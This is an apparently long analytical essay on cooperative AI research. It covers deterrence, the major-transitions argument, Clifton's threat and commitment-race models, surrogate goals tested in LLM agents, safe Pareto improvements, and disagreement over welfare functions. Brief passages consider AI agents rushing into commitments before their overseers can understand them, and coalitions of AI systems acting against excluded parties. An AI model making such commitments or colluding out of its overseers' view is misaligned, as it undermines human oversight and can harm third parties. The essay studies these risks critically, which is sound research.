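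It is much less clear that deterrence explains the difference. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, and about 62 per cent of them included a stretch of 64 years with five large wars or fewer. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another century before it became statistically distinguishable from luck. He does not rule out a modest change in the underlying risk, and *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports that other researchers have found a downward trend in war. But the fact that destruction has not increased so far is a weak test of a weapon whose main danger is a rare catastrophe. If the risk of nuclear war were one in 200 every year, the chance of eighty years without one would still be 67 per cent.

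Deterrence also costs money, even when it works. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, 19 per cent more than the year before (The Straits Times, *US leads record rise in spending on nuclear arsenals, campaign group says*, 2026). *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that keep the peace by arming. In this model, each state must spend more to deter the other when attacking is easier, which leaves both worse off.

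Gains in coercive skill probably do cancel out to some extent, but they still leave losses. Whether shared cooperative skill does more good than harm depends on how these losses compare with the gains from cooperation, and Dafoe and colleagues don't estimate either. Cooperation could also reduce the losses, since two skilled negotiators might agree to disarm. That would be a better argument for the hypothesis than cancellation, because cooperative skill would be solving the problem that coercive skill creates.

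### Larger structures in evolution and history

Dafoe and colleagues also appeal to history, where they think larger cooperative structures have done better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. They cite the "major transitions" in evolution, in which simple cells gave rise to complex ones, single cells to many-celled organisms, and individuals to colonies. Human societies followed a similar path from tribes to cities, territorial states and eventually globalisation. If cooperation generally beats predation over long periods, better cooperative skill should favour larger, more inclusive and more widely beneficial arrangements.

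The pattern is real, but the list contains only successes. A fair comparison would also count the empires and federations that fell apart, and the small rivals that did well. Bacteria never joined a many-celled body and are still everywhere. Parasites can also thrive inside large cooperative structures, which give them more to live on. In southern Italy, for example, the mafia inflicted losses on a far larger state. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite Pinotti's estimate that a surge in mafia activity cost Apulia and Basilicata 16 per cent of output per person, based on a comparison covering 1975 to 2007.

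Larger groups may have spread because they were better at fighting rather than because they treated people better. Dafoe and colleagues think it plausible that competition between groups drove the major transitions. If so, some of the losing groups were conquered or displaced, and the history that Dafoe and colleagues cite is partly a history of exclusion. Both explanations predict that large structures will be common today, so we can't tell from how common they are which explanation is correct.

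Evolutionary success is also not a measure of welfare. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. Most worker ants leave none, and we can't infer from a colony's success whether life is good for its workers. A cell in a body presumably has no welfare. The biological transitions can show that cooperation makes groups more effective, but the hypothesis is about whether it makes their members better off.

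Human history is more relevant, because people have welfare, but the evidence from it is more mixed. Bressler and colleagues discuss Japan, which three successive warlords unified around 1600 after more than a century of civil war, and China, which the state of Qin conquered in nine years at the end of the Warring States period. Japan then had more than 250 years of peace, and China was generally most prosperous under a single dynasty. These are good examples of larger structures doing better, but the unifiers used force, and Bressler and colleagues acknowledge that the human and material losses in conquering China were very high.

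Bressler and colleagues measure welfare in a way that can leave out the people who are absorbed. In their model, the loser of a war gets nothing from then on and the winner takes everything. Each state's welfare is its expected payoff before anyone knows who will win. Suppose heavily armed peace is worth 40 to each of two states, while a quick war gives 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, at even odds. War then raises each state's expected welfare from 40 to 50, even though one of the two will no longer exist. The model also doesn't include how the winner treats the people it conquers. Bressler and colleagues urge caution about their results and say that states do better to unite by federation than by war, since federation also ends the rivalry but without the fighting.

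Size may not be what made the difference. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that modern states limit conflict through laws, checks and balances, and other ways of dividing power. Older states depended more on the individual ruler and found it harder to make lasting commitments. On this view, a large state is good for its members when something restrains the people who run it. If so, history supports a narrower claim than the hypothesis, namely that large-scale cooperation can benefit most people when the institutions are right.

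### When to restrict cooperation, and who holds power

Dafoe and colleagues leave two large questions open. The first is whether researchers could draw on economics, governance and institutional design to develop a general theory of when restricting certain kinds of cooperation does the most good or harm. The second is whether the effects of greater cooperative skill depend on how power and that skill are distributed.

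A distinction in Skaperdas and Vaidya suggests a partial answer to the question about restrictions. They define "pure conflict" as costly rivalry with no benefits for third parties. Sport is not pure conflict, because spectators enjoy it, and neither is competition between firms, because customers get lower prices. The contest for a prize of 100 is pure conflict. If the two sides agreed to spend nothing and toss a coin, each could expect 50, up from nothing when r is 2, and nobody else would lose. If firms agreed to stop competing, their customers would be worse off. Restrictions on such agreements are therefore most likely to help where outsiders benefit from the rivalry, which fits the usual practice of banning cartels and welcoming arms treaties. The rule is harder to apply to lobbying and lawsuits, which Skaperdas and Vaidya note can bring out the truth but can also spread misinformation.

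The coin toss gives each side an equal chance because the two are equally strong. If one side would win a fight four times out of five, it has no reason to accept a fair coin, and will probably hold out for something close to 80 per cent of the prize. The settlement would then reproduce the inequality between them, as the simulated war over a territory does. Skaperdas and Vaidya make the same point about peace agreements, whose terms depend at least partly on how heavily each side has armed. Better cooperative skill would benefit the weaker party by helping it avoid a war it would lose, but would not by itself get that party a better share.

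Later work has not settled the question. The Cooperative AI Foundation still asks, in a call for research proposals, whether particular capabilities are likely to help or harm cooperation on balance.

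## Threats and commitment in the Center on Long-Term Risk agenda

Dafoe and colleagues hoped that gains in coercive skill would largely cancel out. Clifton was more worried that one agent would threaten another, the other would refuse its demand, and the first would carry out the threat. Much of his agenda concerns when agents believe such threats and how to limit the damage if neither side backs down.

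### What makes coercion a failure of cooperation

Clifton models a threat as a game between a Target and a Threatener, who demands something such as a transfer of resources. The Target's payoff comes first in each cell of the payoff matrix.

| | Threatener makes the threat | Threatener makes no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If Target gives in, it transfers 5 to Threatener and nothing is wasted. If Target refuses, Threatener carries out the threat and the two lose a combined 12. Both would prefer any other outcome in the table, and this outcome is the only reason coercion counts as a failure of cooperation.

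The group had a reason to care most about executed threats. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, describes threats as an important form of s-risk and wants above all to avoid the worst cases, in which a threat is carried out. Clifton adds that when AI systems act on people's behalf, a threatener could attack the system's own resources or whatever its human overseer values most, and he thinks the latter might be much worse.

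Clifton's agenda allows for some threats. In his sketch of how learning agents could cooperate, the agents agree on a joint policy, watch for departures from it, and switch to a punishment policy when they detect one. At the extreme, an agent would keep the defector as badly off as possible for the rest of the game. Clifton calls this kind of strategy "extremely dangerous" and suggests training more forgiving punishments. One danger is that, if detection is imperfect, a single false alarm would start a permanent punishment even though nobody had defected.

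### Why a single threat is hard to believe

The table assumes that Threatener always follows through, which Clifton concedes is an oversimplification. In the fuller version, Threatener first decides whether to make a threat, then Target decides whether to give in, and if Target refuses, Threatener decides whether to carry out the threat.

Reasoning backward from the last move shows what rational players would do. Once Target has refused, carrying out the threat would leave Threatener 2 worse off than backing down and wouldn't change Target's decision, so Threatener backs down. Target can foresee this and refuses, which leaves Threatener with no reason to make the threat. Game theorists call strategies that are rational at every stage a subgame perfect equilibrium. If the analysis is right, rational agents who meet only once never carry out threats.

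Clifton gives several reasons why agents might carry out threats even when it hurts them. Agents who meet repeatedly can build a reputation by doing what they said they would. People also punish others even when they lose by it, as the Ultimatum Game shows. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept a penny, but people typically reject unfair splits. Clifton treats rejecting an unfair split as equivalent to carrying out a threat. He thinks AI systems might do the same if humans control them or if they pick up humanlike habits by training with other agents.

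A threatener can also make backing down impossible or expensive. Suppose, for example, that Threatener deposits 3 with someone who will keep the money if Threatener makes a threat and doesn't carry it out. If Target refuses, Threatener now loses 3 by backing down and only 2 by going ahead, so it will go ahead. Target knows this and gives in, because it would lose 5 by giving in and 10 by refusing. Threatener gets its deposit back and gains 5. The fine that kept both sides cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma also worked without anyone having to pay it. Clifton notes that the law doesn't usually let a threatener ask to be locked up for failing to carry out a threat. He asks how much worse or better off societies would be if anyone could commit to anything.

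Clifton expects AI to make this question more pressing. AI systems may be able to inspect one another, rewrite themselves or build successors with fixed instructions, and each of these could serve as a commitment device. He also considers the possibility that AI will make commitments less credible. Machines lack the visible signs of anger that make a human threat convincing, and if they become harder to interpret, others will have less reason to believe what they say about themselves. He wonders whether agents might rush to make commitments while their overseers can still understand them.

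The clearest model of mutual inspection comes from Moshe Tennenholtz, who in 2004 described games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players do this, both get −1. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets −2 at best, so neither has a reason to switch. Clifton sees this as a route to cooperation but notes that if two robots make their moves by pressing buttons, reading a robot's code doesn't prove that it will press the button its program chose.

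Readable code would also help a threatener. A program that plainly carries out its threat whenever the target refuses commits the threatener as effectively as the deposit does. But a target can commit itself the same way, with a program that plainly never gives in. If each side locks in its program before reading the other's, the threatener's program carries out the threat.

### Commitment races

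Clifton takes the term "commitment race" from Daniel Kokotajlo and illustrates it with the game of Chicken. In this game, cooperating means making no commitment, and defecting means committing to carry out a threat unless the other side meets one's demands.

| | Player 2 makes no commitment | Player 2 commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 makes no commitment** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1 commits** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

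In the version with cars, a driver commits by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver now has a choice between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing, and swerves. Whoever throws out the wheel first gets 1, so both drivers want to be first. If both do it at the same moment, they crash.

Some added assumptions show why it is hard to stay out of such a race. Suppose two players who both race are equally fast, with a 5 per cent chance of committing simultaneously. Their wins and losses otherwise balance, so each expects −0.5. If neither races and they fall back on the random equilibrium described earlier, each expects −0.1. A player who races alone gets 1, and a player who holds back while the other races gets −1. Each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so the race turns Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players race, and each expects to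 lose five times as much as if neither had. The game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma for any chance of a tie between 1 and 10 per cent.

Clifton thinks that letting agents see what the others are doing could help or hurt, because it makes commitments easier to prevent but also more worth making. A country that watches a rival closely is likely to notice it building a doomsday device and can object in time. But a driver in a game of chicken gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel unless the other driver can see it. Clifton leaves open when each effect is stronger.

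Taking away the power to commit would also do harm. Clifton cites experiments by Kai Quek in which people playing a war game went to war much more often when they couldn't enforce their commitments. He also links enforceable contracts to large gains from trade. To keep bargaining peaceful, he suggests a more careful commitment, to carry out a threat only if the other side rejects a stated split of the prize.

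### Surrogate goals

The agenda's most unusual proposal, surrogate goals, is meant to make threats harmless when they do go wrong. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld suggested the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published and named it in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, independently proposed something similar.

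In Baumann's example, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If the change works, Bob threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, because she now finds the sphere horrifying. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a sphere rather than killing her. Humans can't easily change their goals like this, so Baumann had AI systems in mind.

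Clifton adds the surrogate goal to the threat game as a new column. It is slightly cheaper to threaten than the true goal.

| | Threat against the true goal | Threat against the surrogate goal | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

The numbers for Target show its real losses. The agent representing Target has adopted the surrogate goal, so it counts a refusal as a loss of 10 in both threat columns and reacts to both threats alike. Threatener does equally well from either threat if Target gives in, and slightly better from the surrogate threat if Target refuses, so it has no reason to threaten the true goal.

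If Target refuses half the time, it expects to lose 7.5 under the old threat (the average of 5 and 10) and 2.5 under the surrogate threat (the average of 5 and 0). Threatener's expected gain rises from 1.5 to 1.55. Because both sides are better off, a threatener might go along with the arrangement. A target that swore never to give in, by contrast, would hurt the threatener and might provoke it.

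However, Target's remaining loss of 2.5 consists entirely of extorted resources. The combined waste falls from 6 to 0.95 on average, so the cooperation failure has nearly disappeared by the agenda's definition, but the extortion continues at the same rate. Baumann acknowledges that changing one's goals doesn't prevent the loss of resources or stop a malicious agent from using them to grow more powerful, and he says this part of the problem needs its own solution.

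Lowering the cost of a threat can also lead to more threats. With the original payoffs, threatening is worthwhile only if Target refuses less than 71.4 per cent of the time. When the cost falls to 1.9, that limit rises to 72.5 per cent. Clifton requires that a surrogate goal attract "at most marginally more threats". The increase is marginal with these numbers, but that depends on the reduction in cost staying small.

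### Obstacles to making surrogate goals work

Clifton lists five problems, beginning with credibility. Threateners must believe that the agent will act on the surrogate goal, but the goals of advanced AI systems are unlikely to be easy for others to identify. The systems would have to show their goals through their actions, which might interfere with what they actually want. He suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else, so that an agent could prove which goal it had adopted without revealing how it would respond to a threat. Baumann adds that an agent that already has a surrogate goal has strong reason to hide it, since advertising it invites threats, so the agent should announce the change before making it. If the threatener doesn't believe the announcement, the agent faces the same threats as before and is no worse off.

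The agent must also give in about as often as it would without the surrogate goal. According to Baumann, if the change makes threats less profitable, threateners may punish it to discourage others, and they would aim the punishment at the true goal. If it makes threats more profitable, there will be more of them.

This balance is hard to strike without knowing what the other side would lose by carrying out its threats. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, treats private information as a key obstacle, and Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a case in which only the threatener knows what it would lose, for example in reputation, by carrying out each kind of threat. With Clifton's numbers, if Target can't tell whether a particular threatener would lose less by carrying out the surrogate threat, it could allow a wider margin and choose a goal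 that most threateners can attack at a loss of 1. But then threateners gain on average as long as Target refuses less than 83.3 per cent of the time. A Target that refuses 80 per cent of the time, which nobody would have threatened before, now receives threats and loses 1 on average from each.

The same drift could happen in small steps. Clifton points out that an agent that has come to care about its surrogate goal has a reason to protect that goal with another, and then another, each of which must be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last. If each step took 0.1 off the cost, ten steps would bring it from 2 to 1, and the agent might end up giving away far more than with one surrogate goal. Yudkowsky thought this instability defeated the idea. Baumann disagrees because the agent could commit not to change its goals again, though he admits it isn't clear how to implement such a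 commitment.

Clifton also asks whether agents that can read each other's code would use surrogate goals automatically. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe a related device called renegotiation. Each player's program computes the outcome that the default programs would have produced. If that outcome is wasteful, the programs switch to one that is at least as good for both players. This provides the kind of guarantee that surrogate goals are meant to provide, without either player having to adopt a surrogate goal.

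This becomes harder with more than two agents. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each adopts a different surrogate goal. Threatening Alice's sphere now puts pressure only on Alice, while threatening her life puts pressure on the whole family, so Bob may go back to threatening her life. Baumann concludes that agents whose true goals overlap would need surrogate goals that overlap to the same degree. He doesn't know how they could coordinate on this, and some might gain by choosing a goal other than the one assigned to them.

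### Surrogate goals in language models

The remaining item on Clifton's list is how an AI system would come to adopt a suitable surrogate goal. Researchers including Clifton have since tried this with language models. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios, mostly with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner that it will spread damaging rumours unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company says it will burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers aimed to make a model as likely to give in to the second threat as it had been to the first.

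The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired responses. The third used three separate conversations. In the first, a model checked whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. In the second, it rewrote the surrogate threat as an ordinary one, and in the third it responded to the rewritten text. Because the third conversation didn't include the original threat, the model couldn't refuse on the ground that the threat was harmless. The fourth method added fine-tuning to the rewriting step.

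Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step method came a close second and the simple prompt did much worse. Oesterheld and colleagues also tested for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which someone might burn money without any threat, so a model should behave as usual. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, shifting behaviour by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model, while fine-tuning shifted it by about 9 per cent.

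These results are encouraging, but they come from models about two years old when the paper appeared, and only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned. In the three-step test, GPT-3.5 declined to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios remained. Some models had also seemed inclined never to give in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to adjust the prompts to get varied behaviour.

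The experiments tested only the target's behavior, with no threatener who had to believe in the surrogate goal and choose to attack it. The models were also supposed to care equally about both threats, so a threatener would have been indifferent between them, without the small discount that decides the choice in Clifton's table. Oesterheld and colleagues say that one could make an agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but a threatener who overlooked the surrogate goal would then face a more stubborn target. They suggest a better test, which is to measure directly how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

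### From surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in 2022 as the "safe Pareto improvement", a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off however they would have played the original. Chicken is the clearest example of why players need such a guarantee. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that two drivers who each expect the other to swerve won't agree to toss a coin for the right of way, because each expects to do worse with the coin. Even a driver who privately expects a crash has a reason to claim otherwise.

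Their solution is to have the players play the same contest for lower stakes. The players commit in advance to what they will really do for each combination of moves, then write their moves on paper and reveal them together. In one example, each player loses 9 in a crash, and a player who dares while the other swerves gets 5 and the other gets 1. After the change, each loses only 2 for a "crash" on paper, and the one who swerves gets 3. Every result is at least as good for both players as before, and the incentives have the same structure, so the players have no reason to play differently. They still need some reason to swerve, so a double dare on paper leads to a real crash 5 times in 12 and to both swerving the rest of the time.

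The example works because one player has an extra option that raises the joint total, though nobody would choose it alone. Clifton's Chicken has no such option. Every outcome except the crash already gives the highest possible total, 0, and these outcomes differ only in how the players divide it, so by Sauerberg and Oesterheld's test even payments between the players can't help. But a third party can help. The players agree that if both choose to dare, they will instead swerve and each pay an outsider 10, which leaves them as badly off as a crash would. They sell the right to this payment beforehand. If each dares one time in ten, the payment of 20 is due once in a hundred games, so the right to it is worth 0.2. Splitting that price raises each player's expected result from −0.1 to 0, and nobody ever crashes.

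The scheme is neat, but it assumes that utility can move freely between people and that nobody runs out of money. If the crash represents a war, it's hard to imagine either side owing an outsider something as bad as the war and then paying it. Credibility is also still an obstacle, because the players must bind themselves to real actions on the basis of marks on paper. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) addresses part of this problem with commitments that others can verify afterwards.

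A game can also have more than one improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes and found that payments made improvements considerably more common. But payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt, since they could now haggle over the gains. If they fail to agree, they can still play the original game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers a case without haggling, in which someone else chooses the game for the two players and can sometimes tell that one game is better than another without predicting how either would turn out.

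### A warning about the agenda's own research

Clifton discusses the possible harms of his own research in a short section before the technical ones. He says that insights into credible commitment might "increase rather than decrease the efficacy and likelihood" of threats meant to force someone to act. Dafoe and colleagues later made much the same point about commitment. Clifton's proposals give reason for the concern, because a zero-knowledge proof that convinces a threatener that its target has a surrogate goal could also convince a target that the threatener is committed to carrying out its threat.

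He also worries that people might apply idealised models of rationality naively and do more harm than good. He cites Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon*, a history of American nuclear strategists, for the argument that this happened with some formal methods in the Cold War. It could happen again with the one-shot threat game. Someone who concluded from the game that rational opponents never carry out threats would refuse every demand, and would lose 10 the first time an opponent had committed to carrying out the threat or was simply angry.

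Clifton calls the study of these dangers "itself a critical research direction" and proposes historical work on how formal research has influenced real decisions, including the use of game theory in geopolitics. He doesn't say which of his technical questions are riskiest or whether researchers should keep any answers to themselves, so his warning gives little guidance to someone choosing a project.

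### Collusion, exclusion and third parties

Clifton's agenda never uses the words "collusion" or "exclusion". He comes closest to discussing collusion when he asks how learning agents could achieve cooperation in coalitional games, in which some players can team up against others. He treats the coalition as a goal and doesn't ask what happens to players outside it. He also asks whether AI systems that share human goals could cooperate with systems that don't, again without discussing who might be worse off as a result.

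Clifton does mention outsiders in connection with extortion. He suggests case studies of ransomware, hostage-taking, protection rackets and nuclear deterrence, and lists "damages to third parties" among the things to investigate. He means damage from conflict, as when a ransomware attack on a hospital hurts its patients. He also touches on exclusion, without naming it, when he writes that a single dominant actor seems at first sight preferable to several because there would be less conflict. He adds that the matter is probably not so simple, but the complication he mentions is which distribution of power is safest. He doesn't discuss how a dominant actor would treat everyone else.

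The silence is easier to understand in a document about preventing conflict, and the Center on Long-Term Risk says that its research is broader than the agenda. But the silence still leaves a gap in the proposals, because conflict can benefit third parties. Suppose a firm threatens to sell below cost unless a rival raises its prices, and the rival refuses. Customers get cheap goods during the price war. If the rival's AI agent has the surrogate goal of preventing burned money, the firm burns money instead, so the rival is unharmed but the customers don't get cheap goods. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that an ordinary threat may involve a third agent whom the surrogate threat does not affect, and they treat this as a difficulty in working out how the target should respond.

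## Why the conflict agenda sought to avoid conflict rather than maximize cooperation

Clifton wrote little about outsiders partly because he aimed to prevent the worst outcomes, which is a narrower goal than getting AI systems to cooperate. He gave some reasons for this aim himself. Another comes from the mathematics of bargaining, although he did not use that argument. Dafoe and colleagues argued only that widely shared cooperative skill would tend to do more good than harm, and they did not propose to maximize cooperation either.

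### Suffering and threats

According to the agenda's preface, s-risks could arise from malice, by accident or in the course of conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk focused on conflict because it judged s-risks from conflict to be "among the most important, tractable, and neglected", three criteria that effective altruists commonly use to choose between causes. The Center worried most about threats against altruistic values. If an agent cares about the welfare of others, someone who wants its resources can threaten to make others suffer. If the agent refuses and the threatener follows through, the victims may be people or animals with no part in the dispute, so the agenda is concerned with outsiders too.

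The preface says only that such threats "may be" among the largest sources of expected suffering. It mentions the Cold War as a precedent for the danger of threats but gives no estimates.

A made-up case shows how this priority affects the choice of research. Suppose that in 99 of every 100 encounters, two AI systems reach an agreement worth 10. In the other encounter, one carries out a threat and causes suffering that counts as a loss of 500. The average encounter is worth 4.9. A project that makes every agreement 20 per cent more valuable adds 1.98 to this average, and a project that halves the chance of an executed threat adds 2.55. Someone who weighs gains and losses equally will find it hard to choose between the two projects. Someone who cares only about suffering will value the first at nothing and the second at 2.5.

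A reader of the preface asked Clifton whether a focus on s-risks led to different technical goals, since the agenda's headings didn't suggest it. The reader also worried that a particular ethical view might exclude people from a coalition, such as an AI developer who wanted factory farming to spread to the stars. Clifton replied that the focus "definitely leads to a difference in prioritization" within AI safety. For example, it draws attention to the possibility that an attempt to give AI human values could narrowly miss and have very bad results. He added that he had tried to choose questions that would also be valuable to people with other priorities. He did not respond to the worry about coalitions.

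Rohin Shah, who also covered the agenda in his newsletter, thought its importance depended on one's ethics. The focus made sense to him if s-risks far outweigh the risk of human extinction, because he saw few other plausible routes to suffering on that scale. He reasoned that an AI system with no moral concern for people would have little reason to make them suffer when it could do without them. Under other ethical views, Shah expected research on such indifferent systems to be more useful, since he thought they were both more likely and easier to address by technical means. A commenter objected that some of Clifton's questions matter for that research too, such as the question of when people come to believe an AI system's commitments. Shah then revised his review to say that work on the agenda could be quite important for strategy.

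Another commenter disputed the claim that there were few routes to an s-risk. The Center's definition at the time covered any event that caused vastly more suffering than had ever existed on Earth. A civilisation spread across galaxies could cause that much by spending 0.01 per cent of its resources on simulations of nature, or on very realistic video games, if the creatures in them suffered. Shah answered that he had meant cases of widespread optimization for suffering.

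This example also complicates the case for concentrating on conflict, because such a civilisation could be at peace and its members could cooperate very well. The commenter thought that a small group with strong objections might bargain successfully with a mostly indifferent society to prevent this suffering. Concern about suffering can therefore also be a reason to want more cooperation, provided that someone who cares about the victims takes part.

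### What a peaceful bargain has to achieve

Clifton calls bargaining strategies peaceful if they avoid destructive conflict and if rational agents prefer them to strategies that lead to it. The parties don't have to share the gains fairly or find the best possible deal.

In the territory example, if both countries accept the result of a single run of a simulator they trust, each saves the cost *c* of fighting and nothing else changes. If the territory is worth 10 and the first country has a 70 per cent chance of winning it, as before, the first country still expects 4 more than the second.

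This works only if the countries would otherwise fight. If war would cost each side 4, the weaker country would expect −1 from fighting and would rather surrender and get 0. If the stronger country knows this, it can threaten war and expect the full 10, so it has no reason to accept a simulator that would give it 7. Both sides prefer this surrender to war, and it is peaceful by Clifton's definition, though most people would call it coercion.

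The loser of a simulated war also has a reason to start a real one. The stronger country loses the draw three times in ten. It would then get nothing by honouring the result, but an expected 5 by fighting, after subtracting the war's cost of 2. Both countries must therefore be able to commit beforehand to accepting the result.

Peace is harder to secure when each side knows its own strength but not its rival's. Clifton cites the political scientists Fey and Ramsay, who showed that when both sides also know what war would cost and either may reject a settlement, a peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough.

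Suppose, for example, that two countries dispute territory worth 10, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong country beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time, and countries of equal strength have even odds. A strong country can then expect to win 6.5, minus the cost of war. Since a weak country can claim to be strong, a settlement has to offer both countries what a strong one would demand, which comes to 13 minus the two war costs. An even split keeps the peace if war costs each side at least 1.5, but if it costs less, a strong country would rather fight.

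Even this assumes both sides agree on the odds. Clifton wondered how they could agree "without generating a regress of bargaining problems", and suggested that a trusted third party might estimate the odds from public data.

Clifton returned to such misunderstandings in later work that Rohin Shah summarised in 2021. In one example, two players repeatedly divide $10, and the responder always rejects offers below $4. An observer can't tell whether the responder is protecting a reputation or has committed itself to refusing low offers. If the observer assumes the responder is protecting a reputation, it will offer $1 in a one-off game and expect the responder to accept. A responder that has made a commitment will refuse, and both will get nothing. Clifton suggested that agents first talk and agree on a shared model of the game. Each has an incentive to describe the game in its own favour, so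 an agent should abandon the procedure if the other's model differs too much from its own.

### A single dominant actor

The aims of avoiding conflict and promoting cooperation differ most over how many powerful actors there should be. Clifton initially preferred a single dominant actor because conflict would be less likely, "at least after that actor has achieved dominance". But that actor would have no equal to cooperate with. Dafoe and colleagues placed their hopes in cooperative skill shared by many people, so by their standards a world with one dominant actor could be a loss.

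He doubted this preference because international relations scholars disagree about which distributions of power are safest. He also asked how anyone could concentrate or spread AI capabilities without setting off an arms race.

His phrase also covers only the period after dominance, not the struggle to achieve it. Suppose, for illustration, that a race for dominance carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic war and ends all risk of war if it succeeds. A world of several powers that don't race has a 0.2 per cent risk of such a war each year. The cumulative risk in the second world would reach 10 per cent after about 53 years, so the better choice depends on how long that world would last and how much safer the race could be made.

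Avoiding conflict is an incomplete standard for judging a ruler whom nobody can resist. A goal of broad cooperation gives a reason to ask whether other people share in the gains, though neither goal guarantees that they will.

### When sincere cooperators disagree

Cooperation is also hard to maximize because people can disagree about which cooperative outcome is best. Clifton's careful commitments face this problem because they depend on a stated split of the prize. Each agent must do better under the split than it would expect to do in an uncoordinated game of Chicken. With Clifton's payoffs, that expected value is only −0.1, so even a very lopsided split could qualify. The agents need a rule for choosing among the acceptable splits, and Clifton warns that the scheme fails if they use different rules.

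Such rules are often welfare functions, which rank outcomes by combining the parties' payoffs. Suppose two players can agree on payoffs of 10 and 2 or of 6 and 5, and both get 0 if they don't agree. Clifton lists four common welfare functions, which don't all rank the same outcome first.

| Welfare function | What it considers | (10, 2) | (6, 5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | Sum of payoffs | 12 | 11 | (10, 2) |
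| **Nash** | Product of gains over the fallback | 20 | 30 | (6, 5) |
| **Egalitarian** | Smaller of the two gains | 2 | 5 | (6, 5) |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | Each player's share of its own best result | 100% and 40% | 60% and 100% | (6, 5), as the more equal |

The sum also depends on the units used to measure each player's payoffs. Doubling Player 2's payoffs to 4 and 10 changes the sums to 14 and 16, which switches the utilitarian choice to the second outcome. The Nash product doubles for both outcomes, so the same outcome still has the larger product. Two utilitarians could therefore disagree just because they have no common scale for comparing the players' welfare.

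Clifton's learning agents are supposed to agree on a welfare function before they punish anyone for departing from it. Systems trained separately by two developers may skip that step. Suppose Player 1's system pursues the largest sum and Player 2's the largest product. Each may punish the other for what it sees as a departure from cooperation, which leaves both with 0. The systems don't have to be selfish for this to happen. They also fail to agree if Player 1's favours the product and Player 2's the sum, although each is then pursuing the outcome that is worse for itself.

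The danger is greatest with "grim trigger", the permanent punishment that Clifton called extremely dangerous. It appeals to theorists because it can make cooperation stable. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 per round from mutual cooperation, 4 from defecting alone and 1 from mutual defection. A player facing grim trigger gains 1 by defecting now and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation is worth continuing if the player values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But with the two outcomes above, one mistaken accusation at the start of a hundred rounds would reduce the players' combined payoff by 1,100 or more.

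Conitzer and Oesterheld also point out that repeated games usually have a vast number of equilibria, so a player can't work out from theory alone which one to choose. They describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads through a social network. As conditions gradually changed, the group able to sustain cooperation suddenly shrank from every player to none.

Someone who wants only to prevent disaster can treat either agreement as a success, while someone who wants to maximize cooperation has to say which is better. This is a reason to prefer Clifton's aim, but it is weaker than it first seems. Dafoe and colleagues define cooperation by joint gains, so both agreements count as cooperation for them too. Even players who all want to avoid disaster still have to choose the same agreement.

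### Learning agents with different ideas of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, late 2021) tested this problem with simple learning agents. It studied bargaining problems, which it defined as games with several efficient equilibria over which the players' preferences conflict. Clifton and Dafoe both co-wrote the paper, so it also brought the two research programmes together.

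Some of these games have an obvious solution. Suppose two friends want to attend a concert together, and one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If each gets a payoff of 3 from their preferred concert and 2 from the other, a coin toss gives each friend 2.5 on average, and any welfare function that treats them impartially recommends it. But if Bach gives the Bach lover 4 and the other friend 1, while Stravinsky gives each of them 2, reasonable principles disagree. The sum of payoffs favours Bach, the egalitarian rule favours Stravinsky, and the Nash product favours the coin toss, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average.

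Reasonable disagreement about fairness has limits. If one outcome gave the players 15 and 10 and another gave them 1 and 11, no impartial welfare function would choose the second. Player 2 might prefer it, but would struggle to call it fair.

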